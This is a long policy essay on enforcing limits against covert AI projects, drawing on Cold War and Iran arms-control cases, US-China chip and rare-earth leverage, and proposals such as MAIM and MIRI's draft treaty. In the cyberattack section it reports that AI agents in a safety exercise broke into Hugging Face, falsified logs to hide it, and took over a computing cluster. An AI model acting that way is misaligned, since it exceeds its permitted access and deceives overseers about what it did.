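The first inspectors arrived in January 1991, eight months after the protest. The negotiations over their visit had given the hosts time to clean up and prepare cover stories. At Obolensk, staff kept them out of the plague laboratories by claiming quarantine rules. In Leningrad they saw milling machines that could have prepared germs for spraying, and their hosts said the machines ground salt. Alibek, who had been on the Soviet side during these visits, later defected and confirmed the deception.

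After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted that the programme existed and ordered it to stop. In September 1992 Russia agreed to let British and American teams visit any non-military biological site at any time. The teams made four visits and found large production plants in hardened buildings, test chambers, and space for weapon-filling lines. But Russia never opened its military sites. Some of the non-military sites also shared their grounds with other suspicious organisations, and Russia would open those neighbouring buildings only if the visitors gave up visits to other sites.

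Russia also insisted on inspecting Western sites. Its teams asked to see two belonging to Pfizer, the American drug company, which was so worried about its trade secrets that Vice-President Al Gore had to intervene. Kelly believes the industry's anger contributed to the American rejection of a verification agreement for biological weapons in 2001. The visits had ended long before then, and the last step in the process was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans didn't answer.

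The radar is a useful comparison because the same governments were arguing about it in the same years. The Americans refused to sign a strategic arms treaty while it stood. They signed one in July 1991, six months after the first visits had deepened their suspicions about Biopreparat. They were reluctant to withhold the treaty because they wanted Soviet cooperation on several other issues, including German unification, and were afraid of weakening Gorbachev. A harder line might have worked, but satellites could show workers taking down a radar and not what was in a laboratory freezer, and Soviet generals valued the germs more than the radar.

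Some of Biopreparat's plants closed or changed their work, though Kelly isn't sure how much the visits contributed. Many senior managers kept their jobs. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that three military institutes remained secret and presumes that cultures of the weaponised germs are still in storage. In 2021 the American government assessed that Russia still had an offensive programme, according to NDU Press (2023). Russia denies this. More than thirty years after Pasechnik defected, outsiders still can't confirm that the programme has completely stopped.

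### Iran: three halts in 23 years

In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group in exile revealed two undeclared nuclear sites, including a plant at Natanz for enriching uranium. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or, at higher purity, a bomb. Iran was allowed to enrich uranium for peaceful purposes, but not to hide the work from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites.

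The first halt took 14 months. IAEA inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003, and that October Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. American troops had just invaded neighboring Iraq, which must have helped. American intelligence agencies later concluded that Iran had also stopped secret work on designing a weapon that autumn. But Iran gained little from the suspension, and by early 2006 it was enriching again. In 2009 Western leaders revealed a second secret plant inside a mountain at Fordow.

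The next halt took another decade. The United Nations imposed sanctions from 2006, and the European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of the uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Assassins killed several scientists. Iran replaced its centrifuges and by 2013 had installed about 19,000, so the sabotage at most slowed the program.

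A deal did stop the growth. In 2015 Iran agreed to run about 5,000 centrifuges, enrich uranium only to low purity, give up nearly all its stock and accept close inspection, in return for an end to most sanctions. American officials estimated that this lengthened the time Iran would need to produce material for one bomb from two or three months to a year. The deal took effect in January 2016, more than 13 years after the exposure of Natanz, and much of it was due to expire within 10 or 15 years. It worked partly because the Americans dropped their demand that Iran stop enriching uranium altogether.

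President Trump left the deal in May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. Iran began breaking the deal's limits a year later, and from 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In bargaining terms, Iran had learned that r, the chance of being punished despite complying, was high.

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan on 22 June. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its Supreme Leader and starting a longer war in which the same sites came under fire. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants that the IAEA knew to be working in June 2025. IAEA head Rafael Grossi said in October 2026 that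 his agency had seen no attempt to repair them.

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the first attack began, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA doesn't know where that stock is now. It also doesn't know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025 and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when Israel attacked, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

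Inspectors have had no access to the bombed sites since. In November 2026 the IAEA asked for "incremental steps" towards their return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran's deputy foreign minister refused until the war was definitively over and Iran's conditions had been met. He also suspected that the request was a way to measure how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). An Iranian ambassador argued that holding Iran responsible for the gap in monitoring was blaming the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, an Iranian state outlet. Even if this is an excuse, Iran does have the same reason to keep inspectors out that Iraq once had.

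The strikes stopped Iran's centrifuges, at least at the sites outsiders know about, but that is a weak test of success. A stricter test is what Iran could restart with, and nobody outside Iran knows that. Inspectors could measure the uranium before the bombing, but now they can't account for it. The missing stock doesn't prove that Iran has a hidden bomb programme, but it leaves other governments unsure whether one exists, much as they were about Iraq after Osirak.

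### Two projects that nobody stopped

Russia's 9M729 cruise missile, which NATO calls the SSC-8, shows how little a treaty partner can do when the violator no longer cares about the treaty. The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a missile forbidden by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, and later put sanctions on companies that worked on it. Russia said that the missile's range was within the limit, and deployed it. The United States left the treaty in 2019 (The Washington Times, 2020). Russia kept the missile, and Ukraine says that Russian forces have since fired it at Ukrainian targets. The threat to leave the ABM Treaty over the Krasnoyarsk radar had some force because Gorbachev wanted to keep that treaty and sign another, whereas leaving the INF Treaty freed Russia from a limit that it was already breaking.

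China's nuclear programme in the 1960s violated no treaty, but both superpowers considered destroying it. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out Khrushchev about acting together, without success. The following year Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that an attack might delay the programme by only four or five years and that the Americans couldn't be confident of having found every important site. President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it used enriched uranium, so a raid based on their understanding might well have missed the facilities that mattered. In 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops had fought on their border, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to a Soviet strike on China's nuclear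 sites. The Americans discouraged the idea, and the Soviets did not attack the sites. Fear of a strike probably helped bring China into border talks that autumn, but China kept its weapons, even though it was much weaker than either superpower.

### The cases side by side

| | Cuba | Krasnoyarsk | Biopreparat | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was hidden | Nuclear missiles and launch sites | The purpose of a radar in a forbidden place | Germ weapons research and production | Uranium enrichment and work on weapon design |
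| How others found it | Spy plane | Satellite | Defector | Exiles, then inspectors and spies |
| Proof for others | Photographs at the United Nations | Photographs and a site visit, both disputed | Defectors' accounts and partial inspections | IAEA inspections and samples |
| Threat | Quarantine, air strike, invasion | No new strategic arms treaty, possible end of the ABM Treaty | Little beyond private protest | Sanctions, sabotage, bombing |
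| Offer | No invasion, Jupiters out of Turkey | Progress on arms control | Cooperation, mostly never delivered | Sanctions relief and some permitted enrichment |
| Detection to halt | 2 weeks | 4 years to a pause, 6 to a promise of removal | 2½ years to an official order, no confirmed halt | 14 months, then 13 years, then 23 years |
| What survived | The missiles, back in the Soviet Union | Know-how and perhaps some support buildings | Military institutes, staff, probably cultures | Know-how, and uranium of unknown whereabouts |

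The earlier calculation assumed that a detected AI project has between zero and five years of work left, with every length in that range equally likely. The next table applies that calculation to the dates of the historical cases, and adds a slower scenario in which between zero and 13 years of work are left. Each percentage is the share of projects that would be stopped before they finished if the halt took as long as it did in the historical case.

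| Halt | Time since detection | Up to 5 years of work left | Up to 13 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuba, Khrushchev agrees | 2 weeks | 99% | Over 99% |
| Iran, first suspension | 1 year 2 months | 77% | 91% |
| Biopreparat, Yeltsin's order | About 2½ years | 50% | 81% |
| Krasnoyarsk, construction stops | 4 years 3 months | 15% | 67% |
| Krasnoyarsk, unconditional promise | 6 years 2 months | 0% | 53% |
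| Iran, 2015 deal takes effect | 13 years 5 months | 0% | 0% |

These figures flatter the slower halts. They count Yeltsin's order as if everyone had obeyed it, and Iran's first suspension as if it had lasted. They also start the clock late for Biopreparat, since the anthrax deaths came ten years before the defection.

The halt in Cuba was fast but came with a real danger of nuclear war, while the halts that relied on patience took years. Only Iran's 2003 suspension was fairly quick without a direct nuclear confrontation, and Iran had no nuclear weapons and faced an American army in a neighboring country. For a covert project in a nuclear-armed state, a T of a few years seems a better guess than a few months, unless the coalition is willing to raise widespread fears of war.

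### What is different about AI

Because a missile can be in only one place at a time, the Americans could count 42 of them on ships and know that those 42 were no longer in Cuba. But if a state hands over a file of model weights, the coalition learns nothing about how many copies remain. Biopreparat is the most similar of the four cases, because scientists can grow a dangerous quantity of germs from a few vials. After three decades, nobody has found a way to show that no vials remain.

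Nitze and Timbie's test can be applied to a hypothetical covert AI project that spent two years collecting chips, five years developing its methods and one year training its model. If a coalition takes the chips and every copy of the weights, the owner needs three years to recover, because it still has the methods. If one copy of the weights survives, the owner needs only two years, a quarter of the time the original project took. The seizure might still be worth carrying out, but the coalition would need to keep watching the owner's supply of chips.

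An AI project could also move faster than any of these programmes did. Iran needed years to build and install centrifuges, which gave other countries a long time to argue about them. A project that already has its chips could improve by changing its software, and outsiders might see no sign of it. Kennedy gave his speech six days after first seeing the photographs, but he had clear pictures and a small group of advisers. The Reagan administration was still debating its options more than a year after the satellite found the radar. If AI systems were doing much of the hidden project's research, a year of debate might use up most of the time available to respond.

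An AI project might be quicker to stop. Workers took months to begin dismantling the radar after Gorbachev promised to remove it, whereas the owner of a data centre can cut the power in minutes. The coalition would still want inspectors inside before it lifted any sanctions.

Getting inspectors inside would be difficult, and they might not learn much there. Medium-range missile sites have no civilian use, but companies run thousands of data centres, and a secret one may look just like them. Biopreparat's staff had to invent a use for their milling machines and hope that nobody looked closely, but the staff of a covert AI site could delete a training run and start a real weather model before the inspectors reached the site.

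The accused state would probably ask for visits of its own, as Russia did. If the United States accused China, Chinese inspectors might want to see the data centres of American AI companies, which guard their code and customers' data at least as closely as Pfizer guarded its drugs. Chinese companies would have the same worry if China made the accusation. Governments could agree on rules for such visits before anyone was under suspicion. The British and Americans had to negotiate theirs with the Soviet Union after the accusation, which gave the Soviets months to clean up their sites.

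## The leverage the United States, China and other states hold today

Unlike the Cold War rivals, China and the United States each make things that the other's industries can't easily buy elsewhere, and in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly used this dependence against each other. These disputes give some idea of how much pressure each country can apply and withstand, although neither was trying to shut down an AI project.

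### Who controls the supply of chips

Several countries contribute to every advanced AI chip. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan with lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of this memory.

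The United States has the strongest position in the AI chip supply chain. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a fact sheet from C4ADS, an American non-profit that tracks illicit trade, attributes this to the American technology in the most advanced designs. Since 2022 anyone selling the fastest chips to China has needed an American licence, which the government refuses by default. For chipmaking machines and memory, Washington also relies on allied governments to enforce similar limits. If the Netherlands sold China its best lithography machines, American control over chip design would eventually matter much less.

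China can do most of these steps itself, though not as well. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older machines. Remler's *Red Lines* (2026) notes that GLM-5, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in February 2026, works with Huawei chips and scored just behind leading American models on popular coding tests. This suggests that Chinese AI would survive losing access to Nvidia's chips, although it doesn't show that Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China's chip industry is "probably many years behind", though he was defending his government's chip policy at the time.

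For a covert project, domestically made chips partly make up for their slowness because no foreign company has a record of selling them.

### What export controls have and have not stopped

For the data company WireScreen, Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government purchasing records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*. He found restricted Nvidia chips in them years after the controls began, and traced the trade through a network of 374 companies, including shell firms and other middlemen. Some notices named the Nvidia product openly on official military purchasing sites, while in other cases sellers disguised American chips inside servers they described as Chinese. Costello concludes that the controls caused "friction and shortages" but did not stop the military from getting the chips.

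C4ADS looked at contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. Sellers often put them in large mixed orders, where American regulators were less likely to notice them. One buyer, an institute under China's industry ministry, ordered four A100s, which the United States has restricted since 2022.

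These records prove that chips get past the controls, but they are weak evidence of how many. Fifty-six chips are a tiny number compared with the 500,000 H100e of the covert project in Plan A. But both studies could count only documented purchases, and a secret project wouldn't publish a tender. A purchase notice also doesn't prove that the chips arrived.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad without importing any. On 16 November 2026 the American government tightened its rules on this. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

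The US government has been less firm about direct sales to China. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was still the best China could buy with a licence. But that same week President Trump suggested he might allow sales of the better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. He also reportedly put off some tougher limits before visiting China, and told reporters he didn't want to insult his hosts just before he arrived. Remler adds that as of June 2026, Washington had not sanctioned any Chinese AI developer since 2024.

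So the United States has penalties in reserve, which would be useful in a crisis. But a Chinese government estimating p, the chance that Washington would carry out a threat, would also notice how readily Washington postpones its penalties. The threat to withhold chips may also be weakening. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and the United States can't gain much by withholding chips that China has decided not to buy.

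### Chips that a project already has

An embargo stops a covert project from getting new chips but doesn't disable the ones it already has. If 10 percent of the project's chips break down each year and can't be replaced, it still has 59 percent of them after five years (0.9⁵). A project that started with 1.5 million H100e, the AI Futures Project's median estimate for China, would have about 890,000 left.

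The share of work lost is smaller than the share of chips lost, because each chip keeps running until it fails. The table shows this for three invented loss rates, assuming the losses come at the end of each year.

| Chips lost each year | Chips left after five years | Work done in five years, compared with no losses |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 82% |
| 20% | 33% | 67% |
| 30% | 17% | 55% |

Better methods could make up for even this loss. If the loss were 10 percent a year, a project whose methods became 11 percent more efficient each year wouldn't slow down.

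Smuggling would probably make little difference to a large project. Replacing a tenth of its 1.5 million chips in the first year would take 150,000 chips. At about $30,000 each, the average price in the C4ADS contracts, they would cost $4.5 billion. A major power could afford that, but it would have difficulty hiding so many deliveries. The contracts C4ADS found average about 100 chips a year, and even a hundred times that number would replace only 7 percent of the losses. A domestic factory could replace far more, if inspectors weren't watching it.

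An embargo would damage the owner's declared data centres more than its covert project, because the declared centres have to keep growing to match foreign rivals. In the earlier inequality, an embargo raises H, the harm the owner suffers by refusing to stop.

The difference between stock and flow also creates a dilemma for chip sellers. A country that relies on foreign chips has more to lose from an embargo, but each sale adds to the stock of chips that an embargo can't take away. If Trump lets China buy Blackwell chips, a later president could threaten to stop deliveries, but China would keep the chips that had already arrived.

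### China's rare earths and factories

Rare earths are a group of 17 metals that manufacturers use in strong magnets, engines, missiles and chipmaking. They aren't rare, but they are difficult to refine, and China does most of the refining. In 2024, China mined 60 percent of magnet rare earths and refined 91 percent, according to International Energy Agency figures cited in The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026). China processes close to 100 percent of heavy rare earths, such as dysprosium and terbium, according to Gracelin Baskaran in CSIS's *Analyzing the Escalating U.S.-China Trade Conflict and Rare Earth Export Restrictions*. The Business Times' *Trump’s minerals push has yet to loosen China’s grip* reports that American factories could make about 4,500 tonnes of the main type of rare-earth magnet in 2025, while Chinese factories could make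 about 210,000.

In April 2025, during a tariff dispute with the United States, China began requiring export licences for seven medium and heavy rare earths. It announced much broader controls that October and then suspended them, but the April rules stayed in force. Kern (2026), in *Yttrium’s 125-Fold Price Gap Looms Over Trump-Xi Talks In Shenzhen*, describes the April rules' effect on yttrium, which protects the blades of jet engines and gas turbines. By November 2026, a tonne of yttrium cost about $1.15 million in Europe and $9,144 in China.

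It is harder to say how much the United States has lost. American rare-earth imports were still nearly 75 percent below their level before the restrictions, according to a CSIS analysis summarised in Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026). Magnet imports have fallen much less. MiningMX's *China rare earth exports to US fall ahead of summit* (2026) reported that China shipped 512 tonnes of magnets to the United States in August 2026, 13 percent less than a year earlier. Center on Global Energy Policy's *Chinese customs data reveal deeper US dependence on Chinese rare earths* gives a total of 22,600 tonnes for January 2023 to April 2026, or 565 tonnes a month, so August was only about 9 percent below the average for that period. The figures probably differ because American companies mostly buy finished magnets, while the 75 percent figure also covers other forms of rare earths.

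China's leverage has the same weakness as an embargo on chips. A complete ban on rare-earth exports could delay new American data centres, for example by holding up the gas turbines that would power them, but existing data centres would keep running.

Replacing Chinese suppliers takes years. Lynas, an Australian company, doesn't expect to produce yttrium until 2028. Mint's *While US-China agreement offers trade relief* reports research on an earlier trade dispute, which found that affected American firms took three years on average to find a new Asian supplier. McKinsey estimated that American imports from China fell by about $130 billion in 2025, and that other suppliers replaced about two thirds of that. Some replacements were more expensive, such as laptops from Southeast Asia, which cost 20 percent more per unit.

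The United States and China each weaken their own leverage whenever they use it. China's restrictions on rare earth exports give other countries a reason to build refineries, just as American restrictions on chip exports give China a reason to build chip factories. Pentagon purchasing rules that take effect in January 2027 ban magnets containing rare earths from China, according to Investing News Network's *Rare Earths in 2026* (2026). In ten years, a threat to cut off rare earths or chips may matter much less.

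### Who gave way in the trade disputes

When China restricted rare earth exports in the spring of 2025, the shortage disrupted work at Ford and other American manufacturers, and Washington negotiated to restore supplies. CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access* reports that, as one concession, the United States agreed to keep admitting Chinese students to its universities, a week after announcing the opposite. The truce was temporary, as CSIS had expected.

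The two countries clashed again that autumn, when the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms and China announced its broader rare-earth controls. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. China postponed its new controls for a year, while the United States lowered tariffs and postponed the expanded blacklist, which would have covered thousands of Chinese companies, according to The Wire China.

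Each side mostly gave up measures it had only just introduced. China kept the April licences and the United States kept its chip controls. Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, said of China's rare-earth threat that the "bazooka was lowered not surrendered". The outcome fits the distinction between deterrence and compellence, since both governments found it easier to postpone a new policy than to abandon an old one.

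The blacklist matters for covert projects. Costello found that shell companies helped the Chinese military buy Nvidia chips. A rule covering the subsidiaries of listed firms would probably have caught some of these companies. If so, the United States responded to pressure over rare earths by suspending a tool for enforcing its own chip controls.

The truce hasn't given either side everything it wanted. In early November 2026, Bessent and the American trade negotiator Jamieson Greer were still demanding that China deliver the minerals it had promised at Busan, according to The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments*. China was on track to buy the soybeans it had promised for the year but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods, Head Topics reported in *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*.

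China has been cautious too. It said it was "strongly dissatisfied" with the American chip rule of 16 November and would take countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead. But later that month it extended its suspension of a ban on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January 2027. It may be saving its retaliation for later.

After more than a year, the United States has not gotten China to deliver all the minerals it promised, and China has not gotten the United States to lift its main chip controls. Both demands are smaller than a demand to close a project that might decide the balance of power. These failures seem to confirm the low estimates of q for sanctions between great powers, although both governments might press harder if they thought more was at stake.

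### Cyberattack, sabotage and strikes

States could also try to disable a covert project directly, for example with cyberattacks, which AI is making easier. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a 2026 safety exercise, nearly 700 agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done by falsifying logs. According to IFP, OpenAI's models had also taken over one of the company's own computing clusters.

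The agents that took over the cluster were already running on OpenAI's machines, whereas an attacker would first have to get into a covert site, which its owner could keep off the internet. Stuxnet showed that this is possible, but sabotage might only delay an AI project. Suppose each successful attack sets a project back two months, and attackers succeed twice a year. The project then gets eight months of work done each year, so work that should take three years takes four and a half. The delay shrinks if the owner learns to keep the attackers out.

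Armed attacks on data centres have already happened. In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Amazon said that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks showed that ordinary data centres are vulnerable and that a state at war may be willing to hit them. But the locations of these buildings were widely known, and neither host country had nuclear weapons.

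An owner that expects air strikes can build underground, as Iran did at Fordow. A large data centre would be harder to bury than a hall of centrifuges because it needs far more electricity and gives off far more heat. The power use and heat could also reveal the site, so one that is better protected against strikes may be easier to find.

American bombers and missiles could reach sites in China, but China has few non-nuclear weapons that could reach the American mainland, so it would have to rely more on hackers and saboteurs. In 2024 American security agencies said that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of American energy, water and communications companies, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a conflict.

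Nuclear weapons limit both China, which has several hundred warheads, and the United States, which has several thousand. Neither would be likely to start a nuclear war over one data centre, but an attack on one could lead to retaliation and then a wider war. The side under attack also might not know at first how many targets the incoming missiles were meant to hit. Even a small risk of nuclear war could outweigh the benefit of attacking. In the earlier example, the coalition expected to gain 150 by attacking. If it would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war, a 1.5 percent chance of starting one would cancel that gain.

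AI could weaken this limit. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI making research on undersea sensors ten times faster from 2030, producing a century's worth of progress by 2040. Missile submarines are hard to destroy because they are hard to find. If one country learned to track its rival's submarines, it might worry less about retaliation and be readier to attack a covert site. A country that feared its own submarines could be tracked would also have more reason to stop its rival's AI project before the project produced such sensors.

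### Who would join a coalition

The United Nations Security Council can order every member state to impose sanctions, and can authorise force. But China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto such a decision, even when it concerns their own conduct, because the Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully. The Council could therefore act against a covert project in a smaller country, as it did against Iran's nuclear programme, but not against one in China or the United States without that country's consent.

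China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Remler thinks this is partly because China can build alliances with developing countries there. If the Security Council were also responsible for enforcement, China and the United States could each veto any penalty against itself.

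A coalition against China would more likely consist of the United States and the countries that supply chips, memory and machines. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection, which gives them a reason to join, but China could then punish them one at a time.

Japan shows how much harm this could do. China's rare-earth rules were already hurting it more than almost any other country. In September 2026 it received 4,000 kilograms of yttrium oxide from China, down from 51,000 a year earlier. Investing News Network reports that China exported no dysprosium or terbium oxide to Japan in 2026. The Financial Times, cited by Kern, reported in October that Japan was months away from running out of yttrium and had asked Washington to raise the shortage with Beijing.

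In the earlier example, a payment of 15 was enough to bring a reluctant supplier's country into an embargo. Money might not be enough for Japan, because its factories would need rare earths from somewhere else and its partners don't have many to spare. The United States has signed more than 40 agreements on critical minerals during Trump's second term, but most aren't legally binding, Newsroom America reports, and many of the planned American mines and refineries are years from opening. Until they open, a coalition's members may be unable to keep up an embargo for as long as a covert project can keep running.

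### If the United States were the violator

The United States would be even harder to compel. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that it had more than five million AI chips in early 2026. If it got no new ones and lost 10 percent a year, it would still have about three million after five years. If each chip counts as one H100e, that is twice the median estimate of what China could hide at the start.

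China could cut off rare earths entirely. This would hurt the United States, but it has kept its main chip controls through a year and a half of partial shortages and would probably resist at least as hard over an AI project its leaders thought vital.

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have more leverage over American AI than China does. If they stopped supplying chips, memory and lithography machines, the United States would struggle for years to add to its stock of AI chips. But Taiwan and South Korea would be cutting off the country that protects them. All three might join a cutoff if they thought an American project was likely to escape human control, but some of them might welcome the project if they thought it would only make the United States stronger.

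Americans might put more pressure on their government than any foreign country could. IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to help develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Some of these employees could refuse to work on a secret project, or could reveal it. Congress, which the Democrats will control from January 2027, could refuse to fund a government project. The Chinese government doesn't face this kind of opposition. But a US project might not face much either if it had broad support in Congress or if very few people knew about it.

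### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, and a serious accusation would be easier to handle if their officials already knew each other. Officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a round due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that the White House didn't say when the channel would open, what would count as an incident, or what each side would tell the other.

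On 10 November Bessent said the two countries were establishing the channel and expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. In the vaguer Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Neither account mentioned a separate November round of the dialogue.

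None of these agreements limits AI development, allows inspections or sets a penalty for cheating. Bessent has suggested that the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. He may have chosen these dangers because both governments can oppose them without accusing each other. IFP wants the United States to use the talks to prepare ways of verifying a future agreement, which would be more useful against a covert project. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

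Even the incident channel needs more work. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their AI companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on.

Once the channel works, a government could use it to accuse a rival privately of running a covert project, so that the rival could close the site without appearing to give in. But Triolo expects one of the channel's main uses to be reporting AI agents that have broken into computers in the other country. If the United States secretly used such agents to sabotage a Chinese site, Chinese officials might call to ask whether the attack was an accident. A false answer could prevent an immediate war, but if China later discovered the lie, it would have little reason to believe the next American warning about a real accident.

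## Proposals to create the leverage in advance

An embargo can't switch off chips that a project already has, and an air strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war that does more harm than the project would. Some researchers therefore want states to build better leverage before anyone cheats. One proposal relies on sabotage, and another, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), relies on a treaty that the United States and China would enforce together. Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), which would let each side destroy the other's declared chips.

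### MAIM: sabotage without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in March 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They assume that a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all others, so its rivals would rather sabotage its project than let it finish. A government that expects sabotage has less reason to attempt such a project.

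The trigger is any aggressive bid by one state for AI dominance. Each rival decides for itself, without a treaty or a vote, whether that has happened, and chooses from a ladder of increasingly serious attacks. Spies first learn what the project is doing. Hackers or bribed insiders then tamper with the data or software so that the model performs badly. If that isn't enough, the rival can openly hack the site's cooling system or power station, then fire missiles at the data centre, and finally threaten things that have nothing to do with AI.

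MAIM can reach a covert site because the attacker only has to find it and doesn't need the owner's consent. Secret tampering is also the step least likely to start a war, since the owner may never notice it. But tampering the owner doesn't notice is a poor way to compel it to shut down. If the owner blames its engineers for a failed training run, it will hire better ones instead of closing the site. To stop the project rather than delay it, the attacker probably has to reveal itself and say what it wants, which brings both sides closer to missile strikes.

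According to Longterm Wiki, critics from MIRI, RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy object that rivals may be unable to observe AI progress, that the red lines are unclear, that attacks could escalate, and that AI differs fundamentally from nuclear weapons. Covert projects are even harder to observe. The red line is clearer if the states already have a treaty, because an undeclared data centre breaks the treaty even if nobody can prove a bid for dominance. The nuclear comparison seems weakest on timing, because nuclear states threaten to retaliate after an attack that everybody would see, whereas a MAIM attack has to come before the harm, on uncertain evidence, and may not work.

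MAIM's defenders reply that it describes a situation that already exists and could support cooperation and verification later. Great powers can already damage each other's data centres, but that doesn't show they would do it to stop a rival's AI. The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres in 2026 are weak evidence that they would, because the strikes came during a war and had no apparent connection with a bid for AI dominance. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to admit inspectors and show them that it isn't making a bid for dominance, but it also has a reason to hide its data centres from potential attackers.

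The same problem affects the proposal to build data centres in remote places so that a strike would kill few people. It suits a declared data centre, but the owner of a covert one might prefer to put it under a city.

*On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post defending MAIM, says that a state would probably have to undermine nuclear deterrence before superintelligence could give it complete power over the world. The post calls this "a high bar" but says there are several ways it might happen. If the bar is high, a nuclear-armed rival has less to fear from letting the project finish, so its threat to attack the site is less credible. MAIM is therefore most credible when everyone expects superintelligence to undermine nuclear deterrence, which is also when the state running the project would value it most.

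### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI thinks nobody should build superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which could take decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for this purpose. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, or FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The parties would also find existing AI chips, bring them into monitored facilities, and ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes compliance harder to verify.

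The limit on training is low. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computing as the treaty would allow. An H100 running at half its rated speed does about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach the limit in about 12 days. The covert project in Plan A's side branch, with 500,000 H100e, would reach it in 34 minutes.

A low limit gives the treaty a clearer trigger than MAIM has, because a government caught exceeding the limit can't argue that its model wasn't a bid for dominance. But inspectors have to find clusters of a thousand chips as well as clusters of a million. The limit would also become less safe as better methods make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable, so the parties might have to keep lowering it.

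An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. The agreement's penalties would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, followed by sanctions and visa bans. If these failed, the coalition would disrupt the project directly, and could go as far as destroying AI infrastructure.

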